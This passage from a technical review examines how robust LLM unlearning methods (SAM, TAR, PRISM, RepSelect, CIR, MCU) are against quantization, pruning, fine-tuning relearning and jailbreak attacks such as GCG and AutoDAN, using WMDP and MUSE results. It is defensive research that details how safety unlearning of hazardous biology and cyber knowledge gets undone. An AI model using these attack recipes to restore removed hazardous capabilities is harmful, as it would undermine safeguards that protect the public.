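Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold in their main tests, to $10^{-4}$. To limit the damage, it updates only the parts of the network that matter most for the forget set. It scores each module $i$, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block, by the size of its gradient,

$$s_i=\big\lVert\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_f(\theta;D_f)\big\rVert,$$

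and updates only the modules above a threshold, which in these tests meant the top 1% to 10%.

For NPO with retain training on the novels, SURE reduced the 4-bit verbatim score from 66.0 to 0.0 and the answer score from 31.9 to 24.4, about the same as for a model that never saw the novels. Retained knowledge fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With the KL penalty, SURE reduced the verbatim score from 70.9 to 16.1 but did not lower the score for answers about the books. With GradDiff, it blocked most of the recovery but reduced the score on general trivia questions to zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results are very sensitive to the settings.

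Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, make the edit larger by training it through LoRA. They freeze the original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, which give the update

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update can use, and $\alpha$ scales its size. They argue that limiting the directions protects general ability and so permits learning rates of $10^{-4}$ or more. Unlike Khan and Sohel in their simulation, they merge the update into the original weights before rounding, so the update is rounded as coarsely as the rest of the model and can be lost.

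On MUSE with Llama-2-7B, LoRA raised the 4-bit model's retained knowledge from 50.17 to 58.10 for NPO on the novels, and from 40.06 to 44.82 for GradDiff on the news articles. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty, it also moved a measure of privacy leakage from −25.68 to −5.86, where zero matches a model trained without the data. Verbatim recall and correct answers stayed near zero in that case, which is more forgetting than necessary, since a model trained without the novels still gets some answers right.

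Abitante and colleagues searched for LoRA settings that survive rounding, so part of the gain may come from that tuning. The benefit may not carry over to fine-tuning attacks, since the methods Che and colleagues applied through LoRA did worst under tampering. A large update can survive rounding and still be easy to reverse if confined to a few directions.

### Pruning and noise

Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights in a model to zero. This should barely affect the original knowledge if that knowledge depends mainly on larger weights, but it will remove the unlearning if the edit lies mostly in small ones. In the same small TOFU replication, pruning 20% of the weights raised the probability of the correct answer to 0.98 for GradDiff, 0.96 for RMU and 0.33 for SimNPO. At 30%, all three were above 0.93. General ability survived throughout and improved for GradDiff, so a developer who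 checked only ordinary benchmarks might have thought pruning had helped.

GradDiff's largest changes were heavily concentrated in the smallest weights. The number format used in training may be one cause. Developers often keep weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values are further apart for larger numbers. Near 0.02 they are about 0.0001 apart, so an update of 0.00001 is lost to rounding, but near 0.001 the same update survives. If the replication trained its models this way, tiny updates could accumulate only in small weights, which pruning removes first. SimNPO's edit was also concentrated in small weights, but its larger changes probably left more of the edit in the weights that pruning kept.

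An attacker can instead prune weights chosen for their role in unlearning. When Łucki and colleagues did this on WMDP-Bio, NPO held up better than DPO and RMU, but unlearning had also damaged the NPO model more than the RMU model.

Random noise could help show why quantization restores unlearned knowledge. In the earlier example, 4-bit rounding typically shifts weights by 0.007, while 8-bit rounding shifts them by less than 0.0005. An evaluator could add random noise with a typical size of 0.007 to the weights of an unlearned model at full precision. If the knowledge returned as fully as it does at 4 bits, the unlearning would be fragile to any disturbance of that size. If it didn't, the recovery at 4 bits would depend on rounding the weights back to the values they would have had without unlearning.

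*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) uses noise as a defence. The method finds the weights where small changes most weaken forgetting and utility, adds noise to them during unlearning, and updates only the layers most important for forgetting. The paper reports that forgetting survives quantization substantially better on MUSE and TOFU and that utility is maintained. This would make sense if the edits are fragile, but training with noise might also produce larger updates. Telling which effect matters would require measuring the weight changes.

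## Do methods trained to withstand attack keep their advantage?

Adding noise to the weights during unlearning can help forgetting survive quantization. Attack-trained methods extend this idea to other attacks. At each training step they shift the model as an attacker might, measure the forget loss on the shifted model, and update the original weights to reduce it. When the shift is in the weights, the objective is

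$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[\ell_f(\theta+\Delta;D_f)\big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that the simulated attack makes. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) uses one short step in the worst direction, while TAR runs a whole fine-tuning attack. Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the activations instead of the weights. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) doesn't simulate an attack, but adds a penalty meant to keep later fine-tuning on other tasks from undoing the unlearning.

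| Method | What training anticipates | What training leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RMU+LAT | A limited push on the activations at one layer | Changes to the weights, prompts |
| NPO+SAM | One small worst-case change to the weights | Long fine-tuning, prompts |
| NPO+IRM | Fine-tuning on an unrelated task | Relearning from forget data, prompts |
| TAR | 64 steps of fine-tuning | Prompts, pruning, unfamiliar fine-tuning settings |

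### Pushing on the activations

In RMU+LAT, a simulated attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the activations on hazardous text, choosing it so that the model predicts the text better. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, write the forget loss as

$$\ell_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x)+\delta-c\,\mathbf u\rVert_2^2\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon.$$

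This is RMU's loss with the attacker's vector $\delta$ added. To keep this loss small, the model has to move its activation far enough towards the noise target $c\,\mathbf u$ to offset $\delta$. But fine-tuning can change the layers that produce the distortion, and no limit on $\delta$ accounts for those changes.

Yan and colleagues tested RMU with and without LAT on the Harry Potter novels from MUSE. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 100 forget examples, verbatim recall rose from 0.4 to 91.9 for RMU and from 1.0 to 93.9 for RMU+LAT, compared with 99.7 for the original model. After 50 steps on 200 examples, recall reached 33.8 for RMU and 75.3 for RMU+LAT. LAT did preserve more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, scoring 46.4 against RMU's 14.9.

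Che and colleagues; Fan, Wang and colleagues; and Dahlgren and Muhamed also found little benefit from LAT in their comparisons. LAT seems to reduce utility only slightly, but they did not find that it makes fine-tuning attacks harder.

### One step in the worst direction

Researchers first developed SAM to help models generalize to new data. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to the forget loss:

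$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta;D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r)$$

The inner maximization looks for the small weight change that best undoes the forgetting. Over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight line, so with $g=\nabla_\theta\ell_f(\theta)$,

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta^\top g.$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\delta$ points along $g$ and has the full length $\rho$, which gives $\delta^*=\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$. Substituting this back gives

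$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert g\rVert_2.$$

SAM therefore penalizes a steep forget loss. If the loss is flat around the unlearned model, a small change to the weights should bring back little knowledge. Each training step computes $g$, moves the weights to $\theta+\delta^*$, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

The simulated attack is much smaller than a real one. Fan, Jia and colleagues set $\rho=0.01$, measured over all the weights together. The first step of full fine-tuning with the AdamW optimizer at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ moves each weight by about $10^{-5}$. For seven billion weights, the total distance is about

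$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx0.84,$$

more than 80 times $\rho$. If SAM protects against relearning, the flat region must extend well beyond the distance that training checks.

### SAM on hazardous biology

Fan, Jia and colleagues added SAM to three methods and tested them on Zephyr-7B. To test relearning, they fine-tuned the models on biology texts drawn at random from the forget set and averaged the results over five draws. The table converts their scores to WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent, so lower is better except in the MMLU column.

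| Method | MMLU | No attack | 20 texts, one pass | 40 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO+SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| GradDiff | 43 | 27 | 55 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| GradDiff+SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 55 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU+SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 59 |

SAM helps all three methods under every attack here, and it barely changes their scores before the attack. NPO+SAM is the most robust overall. With 20 texts, a model unlearned with NPO+SAM recovers only four points, while one unlearned with plain NPO recovers 17.

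NPO+SAM's advantage over NPO shrinks as the attacker trains on more texts, from 13 points with 20 texts to 11 with 40 and eight with 60. Repeating the same texts is less effective against NPO+SAM than adding new ones. NPO+SAM reaches 55% after one pass through 60 texts but only 41% after three passes through 20, which is the same amount of training. Plain NPO reaches 63% in both cases. SAM may therefore protect best against an attacker with little data.

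RMU+SAM gains less, probably because the attacker could change all 32 layers, while RMU edits only layers 5 to 7 and SAM perturbed only layers 1 to 7. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 gave more resistance than perturbing only layers 5 to 7, which supports this explanation.

Adding SAM to NPO lowers its MMLU score by about two points. NPO alone causes a larger drop, judging by the 58.1% that Zephyr-7B scored before unlearning in the tests by Łucki and colleagues. RMU+SAM keeps nearly all of that score but gives much less protection than NPO+SAM.

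Four other ways to flatten the loss also improved on plain NPO, but none matched SAM. One averages the forget loss over random weight noise, one penalizes its slope, one penalizes its curvature, and one averages checkpoints from the end of training. After three passes over 20 texts, accuracy was 48% with the curvature penalty and 57% or 58% with the other three, compared with 41% for SAM.

### Attacks that SAM did not simulate

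NPO+SAM also resisted fine-tuning on unrelated data better than NPO did. Fan, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned on 60 examples each of news classification, school maths and film-review sentiment, and SAM helped in all three cases.

The next attack used optimized prefixes from the enhanced version of GCG. It undid much of the forgetting in the NPO model, but none in NPO+SAM or the version trained with random noise. Damage to general ability probably can't explain the difference, since the NPO and NPO+SAM models have similar MMLU scores.

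Their explanation is that NPO changes the first few words of an answer too little. Under attack, the NPO model's predictions for the first few tokens were close to the original model's, while the SAM model's were not. A prefix that starts the answer would therefore help less against SAM.

Yan and colleagues tested three other prompt attacks on NPO+SAM and on NPO with retain training. One supplied the beginning of an answer, another spread the request over several turns, and AutoDAN searched automatically for readable jailbreaks. On Llama-2-7B, all three attacks succeeded less often with SAM. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 10.2% to 0.6%. But the MMLU score was 27.9% with SAM, compared with 32.1% without it and 41.8% for the original model.

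On Ministral-8B, supplying the beginning of an answer worked slightly more often with SAM (about 21%) than without it (about 18%). AutoDAN failed completely against both models. The NPO+SAM model's MMLU score was 23.8%, no better than guessing, so its resistance is weak evidence of whether SAM can protect a useful model. These tests also counted harmful replies on many subjects, so they don't directly replicate the WMDP result.

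### News and novels

Both groups ran relearning attacks on MUSE, so their results are easier to compare. The table gives post-attack scores from 0 to 100 for NPO with retain training, both with and without SAM. The rows from Yan and colleagues show results after 100 fine-tuning steps.

| Test | Verbatim text, NPO | NPO+SAM | Answers, NPO | NPO+SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Fan, Jia and colleagues | 56.6 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 54.7 |
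| News, Yan and colleagues | 57.8 | 53.3 | 56.0 | 55.9 |
| Novels, Fan, Jia and colleagues | 67.5 | 58.4 | 45.3 | 38.3 |
| Novels, Yan and colleagues | 17.6 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 35.4 |

Both studies found a gain of about five points on verbatim news text. This gain is small, because even with SAM the attack restored most of the original model's score of 58.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues found almost no gain on the same articles.

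On the novels, Fan, Jia and colleagues found that SAM brought gains of nine points on verbatim text and seven on answers. Yan and colleagues found a gain of only two points on verbatim text and a slight loss on answers. Their attack recovered far less verbatim text from either model, so it may have been too weak to show the same difference. They were also comparing SAM with their own method, although they used the same $\rho$ as Fan, Jia and colleagues.

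A larger $\rho$ doesn't solve the problem. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 on the novels reduced verbatim recall after the attack from 58.4 to 53.0, but raised the score for answers from 38.3 to 40.5. Fan, Jia and colleagues write that the larger value prevented effective forgetting, but both forget scores in their table were still zero before the attack. The larger value instead reduced retained knowledge before the attack from 35.5 to 23.9, compared with 67.0 for the original model.

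### A model that breaks during the attack

Yan and colleagues report that a model trained with NPO+SAM suffers a "catastrophic collapse" in general usefulness under relearning, as measured by questions about retained knowledge. In their main test on the novels, the score on these questions fell from 32.8 to 8.7 after 50 steps of fine-tuning on forget data, then rose to 29.0 after 75 steps and 60.7 after 100.

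An evaluator who stopped after 50 training steps could badly overestimate the model's resistance, because an attacker would keep training. At step 50, the model's verbatim score was 3.5 and its score for answers about the novels was zero, but it could hardly answer the retained questions either. By step 100 it could answer the retained questions again, and its score on the forgotten material had risen to 35.4, compared with 45.9 for the original model.

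Yan and colleagues suggest that SAM leaves the weights unstable, so even small updates cause large changes. Their other runs make it doubtful that SAM is the cause. When they used only 100 forget examples, retained knowledge fell more without SAM (from 30.3 to 6.0 for NPO with retain training) than with it (from 32.8 to 18.4 for NPO+SAM). They also used different loss coefficients for the two methods on the novels, which could have affected how stable the models were before the attack.

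### Protecting activations and weights together

Yan and colleagues' own method, PRISM, combines SAM with protection of the model's activations. They first train a small classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, including activations shifted to fool it. During unlearning, they add a loss that makes the classifier label forget text as harmless, and they apply SAM to this loss and NPO's loss together.

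PRISM also tries to prevent the forget update from damaging retained knowledge. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, it replaces the forget gradient with

$$g_f^\perp=g_f-\frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert_2^2}\,g_r.$$

This removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient. A small enough step along what remains barely changes the retain loss.

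On the novels, PRISM had a retained-knowledge score of 49.6 before the attack, compared with 32.8 for NPO+SAM. After 100 steps of the attack, PRISM's verbatim score was 6.8 and NPO+SAM's was 15.6, but their scores for answering questions were close, at 33.0 and 35.4. PRISM mainly stopped the model from reciting the text, while the attack still restored much of the model's ability to answer questions about the books.

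The advantage did not carry over to the news articles. After 100 steps, PRISM had a verbatim score of 56.0, worse than NPO+SAM's 53.3, although it did three points better on answers. PRISM can also reduce general ability. On Ministral-8B, it lowered the MMLU score from 64.0% to 38.5%, and each training step took 45% longer than for NPO with retain training.

It is unclear which part of PRISM prevents the temporary collapse. Without the gradient projection, retained knowledge fell to 1.3 after 50 attack steps, but it fell only to 21.5 when the activation protection was also removed. If the projection were simply what kept the model stable, removing a second protection should not have helped.

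### Making unlearning indifferent to later tasks

In its usual practical form, IRM adds a penalty for each auxiliary task $i$:

$$\gamma\sum_i\Big\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\ell_i(w\cdot f_\theta)\big|_{w=1}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ stands for the model's output scores, $\ell_i$ is the loss on task $i$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The scores are multiplied by $w$, which is fixed at 1. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the scores would not improve performance on the task. This is meant to make later fine-tuning less likely to disturb what unlearning changed. SAM also penalizes a gradient, but it uses the forget loss instead of IRM's auxiliary-task loss.

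A zero penalty is a fairly weak guarantee because it covers only one way of changing the outputs, while fine-tuning can change every weight. It also does not directly cover an attacker who trains on forget data.

NPO+IRM resisted attacks better than NPO in tests by Fan, Wang and colleagues, although one attack used the same task as the IRM training. The model still loses general ability because of NPO, since IRM adds a penalty to NPO without changing how NPO suppresses an answer.

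IRM isn't designed to handle changes to the activations. In the LessWrong post on probing, removing a single direction from the activations stopped the refusals of ILU-RMU, which adds an invariance penalty to RMU, but this result doesn't show how many correct answers the model recovered.

### Training against whole fine-tuning attacks

TAR simulates much more of the attack than SAM does. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that has already gone through unlearning. They then repeat the following procedure 750 times:

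1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy resists giving hazardous knowledge, and compute the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights.
3. Apply the gradient to the original model, together with a gradient that preserves its behaviour on retain data.

Differentiating through all 64 steps would take a lot of compute, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, much as SAM does with its single step. Even so, running one full attack per update would require 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps, compared with 125 steps for an ordinary NPO run on WMDP.

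How well the defense works depends on the loss used in the second step. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacked copy as bad as possible at predicting hazardous text. With this training, the attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few steps but soon fell again. They got better results by maximizing the entropy of the copy's predictions, which means spreading probability evenly over the possible next tokens. This eventually obstructed the simulated attack at every step.

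TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks differed in their data, optimizer and learning rate, and in whether they fine-tuned the whole model or trained a small set of added weights. The table gives average accuracy after the attacks, and accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects before them.

| WMDP subject | Original, no attack | RMU, attacked | TAR, attacked | MMLU, original | MMLU, TAR |
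|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR does far better than RMU on all three subjects, but it loses an average of 10.6 points on MMLU. The actual damage is greater, since the released biology model can hardly hold a conversation.

The averages also don't show how well the most successful attacks worked, and a real attacker needs only one that works. TAR's biology accuracy was 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across the 26 attacks. If 20 of them had left accuracy unchanged, the other six would have raised it to about 59% on average. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied against attacks that train only a small set of weights and against some learning rates not used in its training.

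### Changing the random seed

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether TAR and RepNoise still withstand attack after small changes to their developers' own tests. It uses only fine-tuning attacks, because the developers don't claim that either method resists any other kind.

A re-evaluation of TAR ran three of the original attacks five times each, with different random seeds. Each attack trained the released biology model for 1,000 steps on hazardous papers at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Changing only the seed made the defence fail in some runs.

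RepNoise also failed when Qi and colleagues tested it on a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They reproduced the published results with the original code, which fine-tuned the model on the examples in a fixed order. When they shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs at each of two learning rates made the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. Deeb and Roger had also broken RepNoise, by searching over more fine-tuning settings.

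Other small changes also had large effects. Qi and colleagues used a different implementation of the same fine-tuning procedure, adjusted the fine-tuning settings, and changed the wording around the test questions. One of their new attacks on TAR raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps and then lowered it, and another used the same schedule with harmless biology text. One possible explanation is that a gradual start helps an attacker get past a defence that works mainly by disrupting the first few steps.

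Some of the accuracy regained after the longer attacks may have come from new learning. A thousand steps of 64 examples amount to 64,000 readings of hazardous papers, enough to teach a model some of the subject. The regained accuracy therefore doesn't show whether TAR had erased the original knowledge. TAR still failed, because it is supposed to stop an attacker from restoring the capability by fine-tuning, even if the model has to learn it again.

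These results are consistent with the independent tests in which TAR did well, because those tests used milder attacks. Che and colleagues used at most 50 fine-tuning steps, and Dahlgren and Muhamed used 500 steps with small batches. Several groups have therefore reproduced TAR's resistance to limited attacks, but not to the longer attacks its developers originally claimed it could survive.

TAR's developers asked Qi and colleagues to test a second version of the model, and the main results use that version. The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and thanks Qi and four co-authors for discussions.

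Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand. They compare this with the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools. For an unlearned model, a similar claim would specify the fine-tuning data, the range of learning rates and the number of steps, and the test would include repeated runs with different seeds.

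## Does it help to choose which representations are edited?

SAM and TAR simulate an attack during training to make the edit harder to undo. Another approach is to edit representations that fine-tuning has little effect on.

The principal components of a model's activations are the directions along which they vary most across a body of text. On biology papers, one of the first directions might respond to any mention of viruses, while the four-hundredth might respond only to the details of one experiment. Gradients have principal components too. If a layer multiplies an activation $a_t$ by a weight matrix, the gradient for that matrix is

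$$G=\sum_t g_t\,a_t^\top,$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens and $g_t$ is the gradient at the layer's output. Directions that many tokens share accumulate in this sum, so they can dominate the update even when the developer wants to remove one narrow fact.

### Why shared directions are a poor place for an edit

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate the problem using the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Training can make the model less likely to answer "Paris" by weakening that fact or by weakening the concept of a capital. If training weakened the concept, an attacker who fine-tunes the model on other capitals would restore it, and the model would answer "Paris" again.

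Across 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning attacks usually reversed only the forgetting that happened after the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%. That threshold comes from trial and error, so it may not hold for other methods or data.

Two papers from 2026 trace the ease of reversing unlearning to the directions it changes. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the leading directions of the activations, where relearning easily reverses the change. Sondej and colleagues measured how much of each weight update fell in the top 50 directions of the forget set. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 34% for a fine-tuning attack, 33% to 41% for standard unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. In Qwen3.5-9B, it ranged from 50% to 62% for the attack and the standard methods, and was about 4% for RepSelect.

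These shares count only the part of each update that lies in the few hundred leading directions the researchers analysed. If there were 400 directions, an even spread would put 12.5% of that part in the top 50. The attack on Llama puts more than an even share in the same directions as ordinary unlearning, but about two thirds of the measured update lies in other directions.

The top directions are more characteristic of the forget set, in relative terms, than lower-ranked ones, so the claim that they are "not forget-specific at all" is also too strong. In the researchers' own measurements on Llama, the top ten directions explain 4.3 times as much of the variance on forget text as on retain text, while those ranked 300 to 400 explain only 1.4 times as much. But the top directions also matter more for harmless text. Each of the top ten explains about 0.45% of the variance on retain text, compared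 with 0.04% for each of the lower ones, so editing the top directions does more damage.

A simplified calculation shows why damping them can still make sense. Suppose an edit of size $e_i$ along direction $i$ reduces performance on the forget set by $G_ie_i$ and causes damage $r_ie_i^2$ on retain text, where $r_i$ is the retain variance. For a fixed total amount of damage, the most effective edit is

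$$e_i\propto\frac{G_i}{r_i}.$$

A direction can have a strong forget signal and still deserve only a small edit if retain text relies on it.

### How RepSelect edits a model

RepSelect changes only the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. It works in four steps:

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the model displays the unwanted knowledge or behaviour more clearly.
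2. With the adapter active, run through the forget set again and add up the gradients for each weight matrix without applying them.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions in each summed gradient and damp them.
4. Discard the adapter and apply the damped gradient to the original weights in one update.

The third step uses singular value decomposition, which splits the gradient into pairs of input and output directions with strengths $\lambda_i$. If $c_i$ is the size of an activation along the $i$-th input direction and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 strengths, damping replaces $c_i$ with

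$$c_i'=\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\,c_i.$$

Everything outside the 512 directions stays the same. RepSelect also damps the output gradients in this way. Damping one side reduces all 512 strengths to $\lambda_{\min}$, and damping both reduces each to $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i$, which reverses their order. With both sides damped, a direction that began 20 times as strong as the weakest of the 512 ends up one twentieth as strong as that direction.

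Without damping, the method made the model forget almost nothing within the allowed limit on disruption. Repeated passes did not consistently improve on a single update. The adapter made little difference on WMDP, but removing it eliminated 14% to 66% of the gain on the other datasets.

Sondej and colleagues now recommend a different version, which takes the directions from retain data and divides by $\lambda_i^2$. This is closer to the calculation above, because the squared strengths approximate the retain variances. In a test of Qwen on facts about famous people, using retain directions instead of forget directions in this version reduced the answer probability after the attack from 37.5% to 23.8%. The main results below come from the original version.

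### Fifteen comparisons under one limit

The researchers tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. From each model they tried to remove WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity, facts about famous people, a willingness to help with animal abuse, and sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing their views). They held all methods to the same small limit on how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text could shift. The attacker then fine-tuned each model for ten passes on related examples that excluded the test items.

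RepSelect had the lowest score after the attack in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. It lowered the answer probability, relative to the original model, 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five standard methods did, with a median of 10 times. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, falling from 64.0% to 63.8% on Llama after biology unlearning.

The ratios are large partly because the other methods achieved so little. On Llama and WMDP-Bio, RepSelect's reduction is 6.5 times NPO's, but NPO had barely removed any knowledge before the attack. The comparison shows that RepSelect can remove more knowledge for the same disruption, but it is weaker evidence about whether the knowledge NPO removed would stay removed.

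The evaluation of CIR, RepSelect's predecessor, also had weak baselines. When Sondej and Yang let the loss on Wikipedia text rise by only 0.1%, none of the competing methods lowered accuracy by more than one point. Even when they allowed those methods a 3% rise, CIR did much better after the attack.

The animal-abuse results are a more direct test of durability, because several standard methods suppressed the behaviour about as well as RepSelect before the attack and then lost almost all of that gain. But RepSelect was not very durable either. On Llama, fine-tuning raised the average probability per token of a harmful response from 12.8% to 17.8%, which is above the original model's 15.6% before any attack and only about 13% below the original model's level after the same attack.

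Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction in each token's probability compounds, making a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely. That is correct for one exact wording, but an attacker would accept any harmful answer, so the practical benefit is probably much smaller. The weaker result fits an earlier warning from Sondej and Yang that the directions behind a tendency may be common across texts. If so, damping common directions would protect the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

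RepSelect's advantage for biology is also smaller when measured on written answers. After the attack, greedy answers from the original Llama model contained 28.3% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect. A model that had never learned the material would also share some words with the references, so the 16.9% may overstate how much knowledge remained.

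### Looser limits, SAM and other attacks

RepSelect kept its lead when the researchers varied the disruption limit. The probability its models gave to the answer after an attack fell from 7.7% at the tightest limit to 0.5% at the loosest. But at the two loosest limits, RepSelect's MMLU accuracy fell to 61.4% and 49.4%, while the standard methods stayed between 68% and 72%. The original model scored 71.3% in this test. Models with equal disruption on Wikipedia text can therefore differ in general ability. RepSelect's useful advantage is at the tighter limits, where its MMLU accuracy stayed close to that of the other methods.

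On Llama and WMDP-Bio, NPO+SAM had an answer probability of 15.6% after the attack, slightly worse than NPO's 14.8%. The researchers tried two sizes of weight perturbation but reused the other settings they had chosen for plain NPO, and tested only one model and dataset. Retuning might help NPO+SAM, but its answer probability would have to fall a lot to approach RepSelect's 3.8%.

The table gives the average probability per token of the correct answer on Llama and WMDP-Bio.

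| Attack | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless biology | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning outside the top 512 directions | – | – | 2.7% |

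Training on harmless biology text and quantizing the model had almost no effect on RepSelect's unlearning, although both restored much of the unlearned knowledge in other studies. RepSelect also withstood prompts with worked examples.

The last row shows one of two adaptive attacks. In it, the attacker computes the strongest directions in its own gradient, removes them, and trains only in the remaining directions. The other attack damps the strong directions, as RepSelect does. Both attacks recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because an attack restricted to the edited directions can't repair anything else. Under the damping attack on animal abuse, RepSelect wasn't the most robust method, since NPO scored slightly lower on Llama and RMU much lower on Qwen.

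The main attack was also fairly small, with ten passes over 282 sentences for biology. Qi and colleagues broke TAR with 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, and nobody seems to have tried an attack of that size on RepSelect.

### Removing the top directions from the loss

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, acts at an earlier stage. CIR and RepSelect filter the gradient after the loss has produced it, whereas MCU changes the activations that the loss measures. Before unlearning, it records the original model's activations on the forget set, takes their mean direction and their top $K-1$ principal components, and removes all of these from an activation $h$. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are these $K$ directions, what remains is

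$$h_{\text{rest}}=h-VV^\top h.$$

It then computes an existing unlearning loss on $h_{\text{rest}}$, the remaining part of the activation. The RMU loss pushes this part towards noise, while the MLP Breaking loss turns it away from its original direction. The main experiments used $K=8$ for biology and $K=32$ for both cybersecurity and the dates of historical events.

Xiao and colleagues ran most methods until accuracy on the forget questions was near chance, so their baselines had lost accuracy that an attack could restore. They then attacked each model by training it on 80% of the facts, for 100 passes on WMDP and 30 on the events, and tested it on the other 20%. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B before and after the attack for MLP Breaking and its variants.

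| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

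Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU alone lowers the post-attack score by 1 to 4 points, while CIR alone lowers it by 12 to 29. The CIR models keep nearly all their general ability, with MMLU accuracy between 63.8% and 65.3%, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

These tests, run by a different group, are the best independent evidence for CIR. They also largely address the objection that the competing methods never made the model forget anything. They support RepSelect only indirectly, because RepSelect replaces CIR's loss and repeated updates with a single damped gradient. No independent test of RepSelect or MCU seems to have been published yet.

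Adding MCU to CIR increases resistance somewhat, but adding SAM to CIR works better on cybersecurity. With RMU as the loss, SAM also works better than MCU on biology, where accuracy after the attack is 33.0% with SAM and 39.5% with MCU, though SAM's MMLU accuracy is about six points lower.

Xiao and colleagues compared checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy before the attack, to separate durability from the amount forgotten. Adding MCU to CIR reduced post-attack accuracy from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. Those gains look real but modest, though a fifth of the data is only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, and the researchers chose $K$ partly by its result after the attack.

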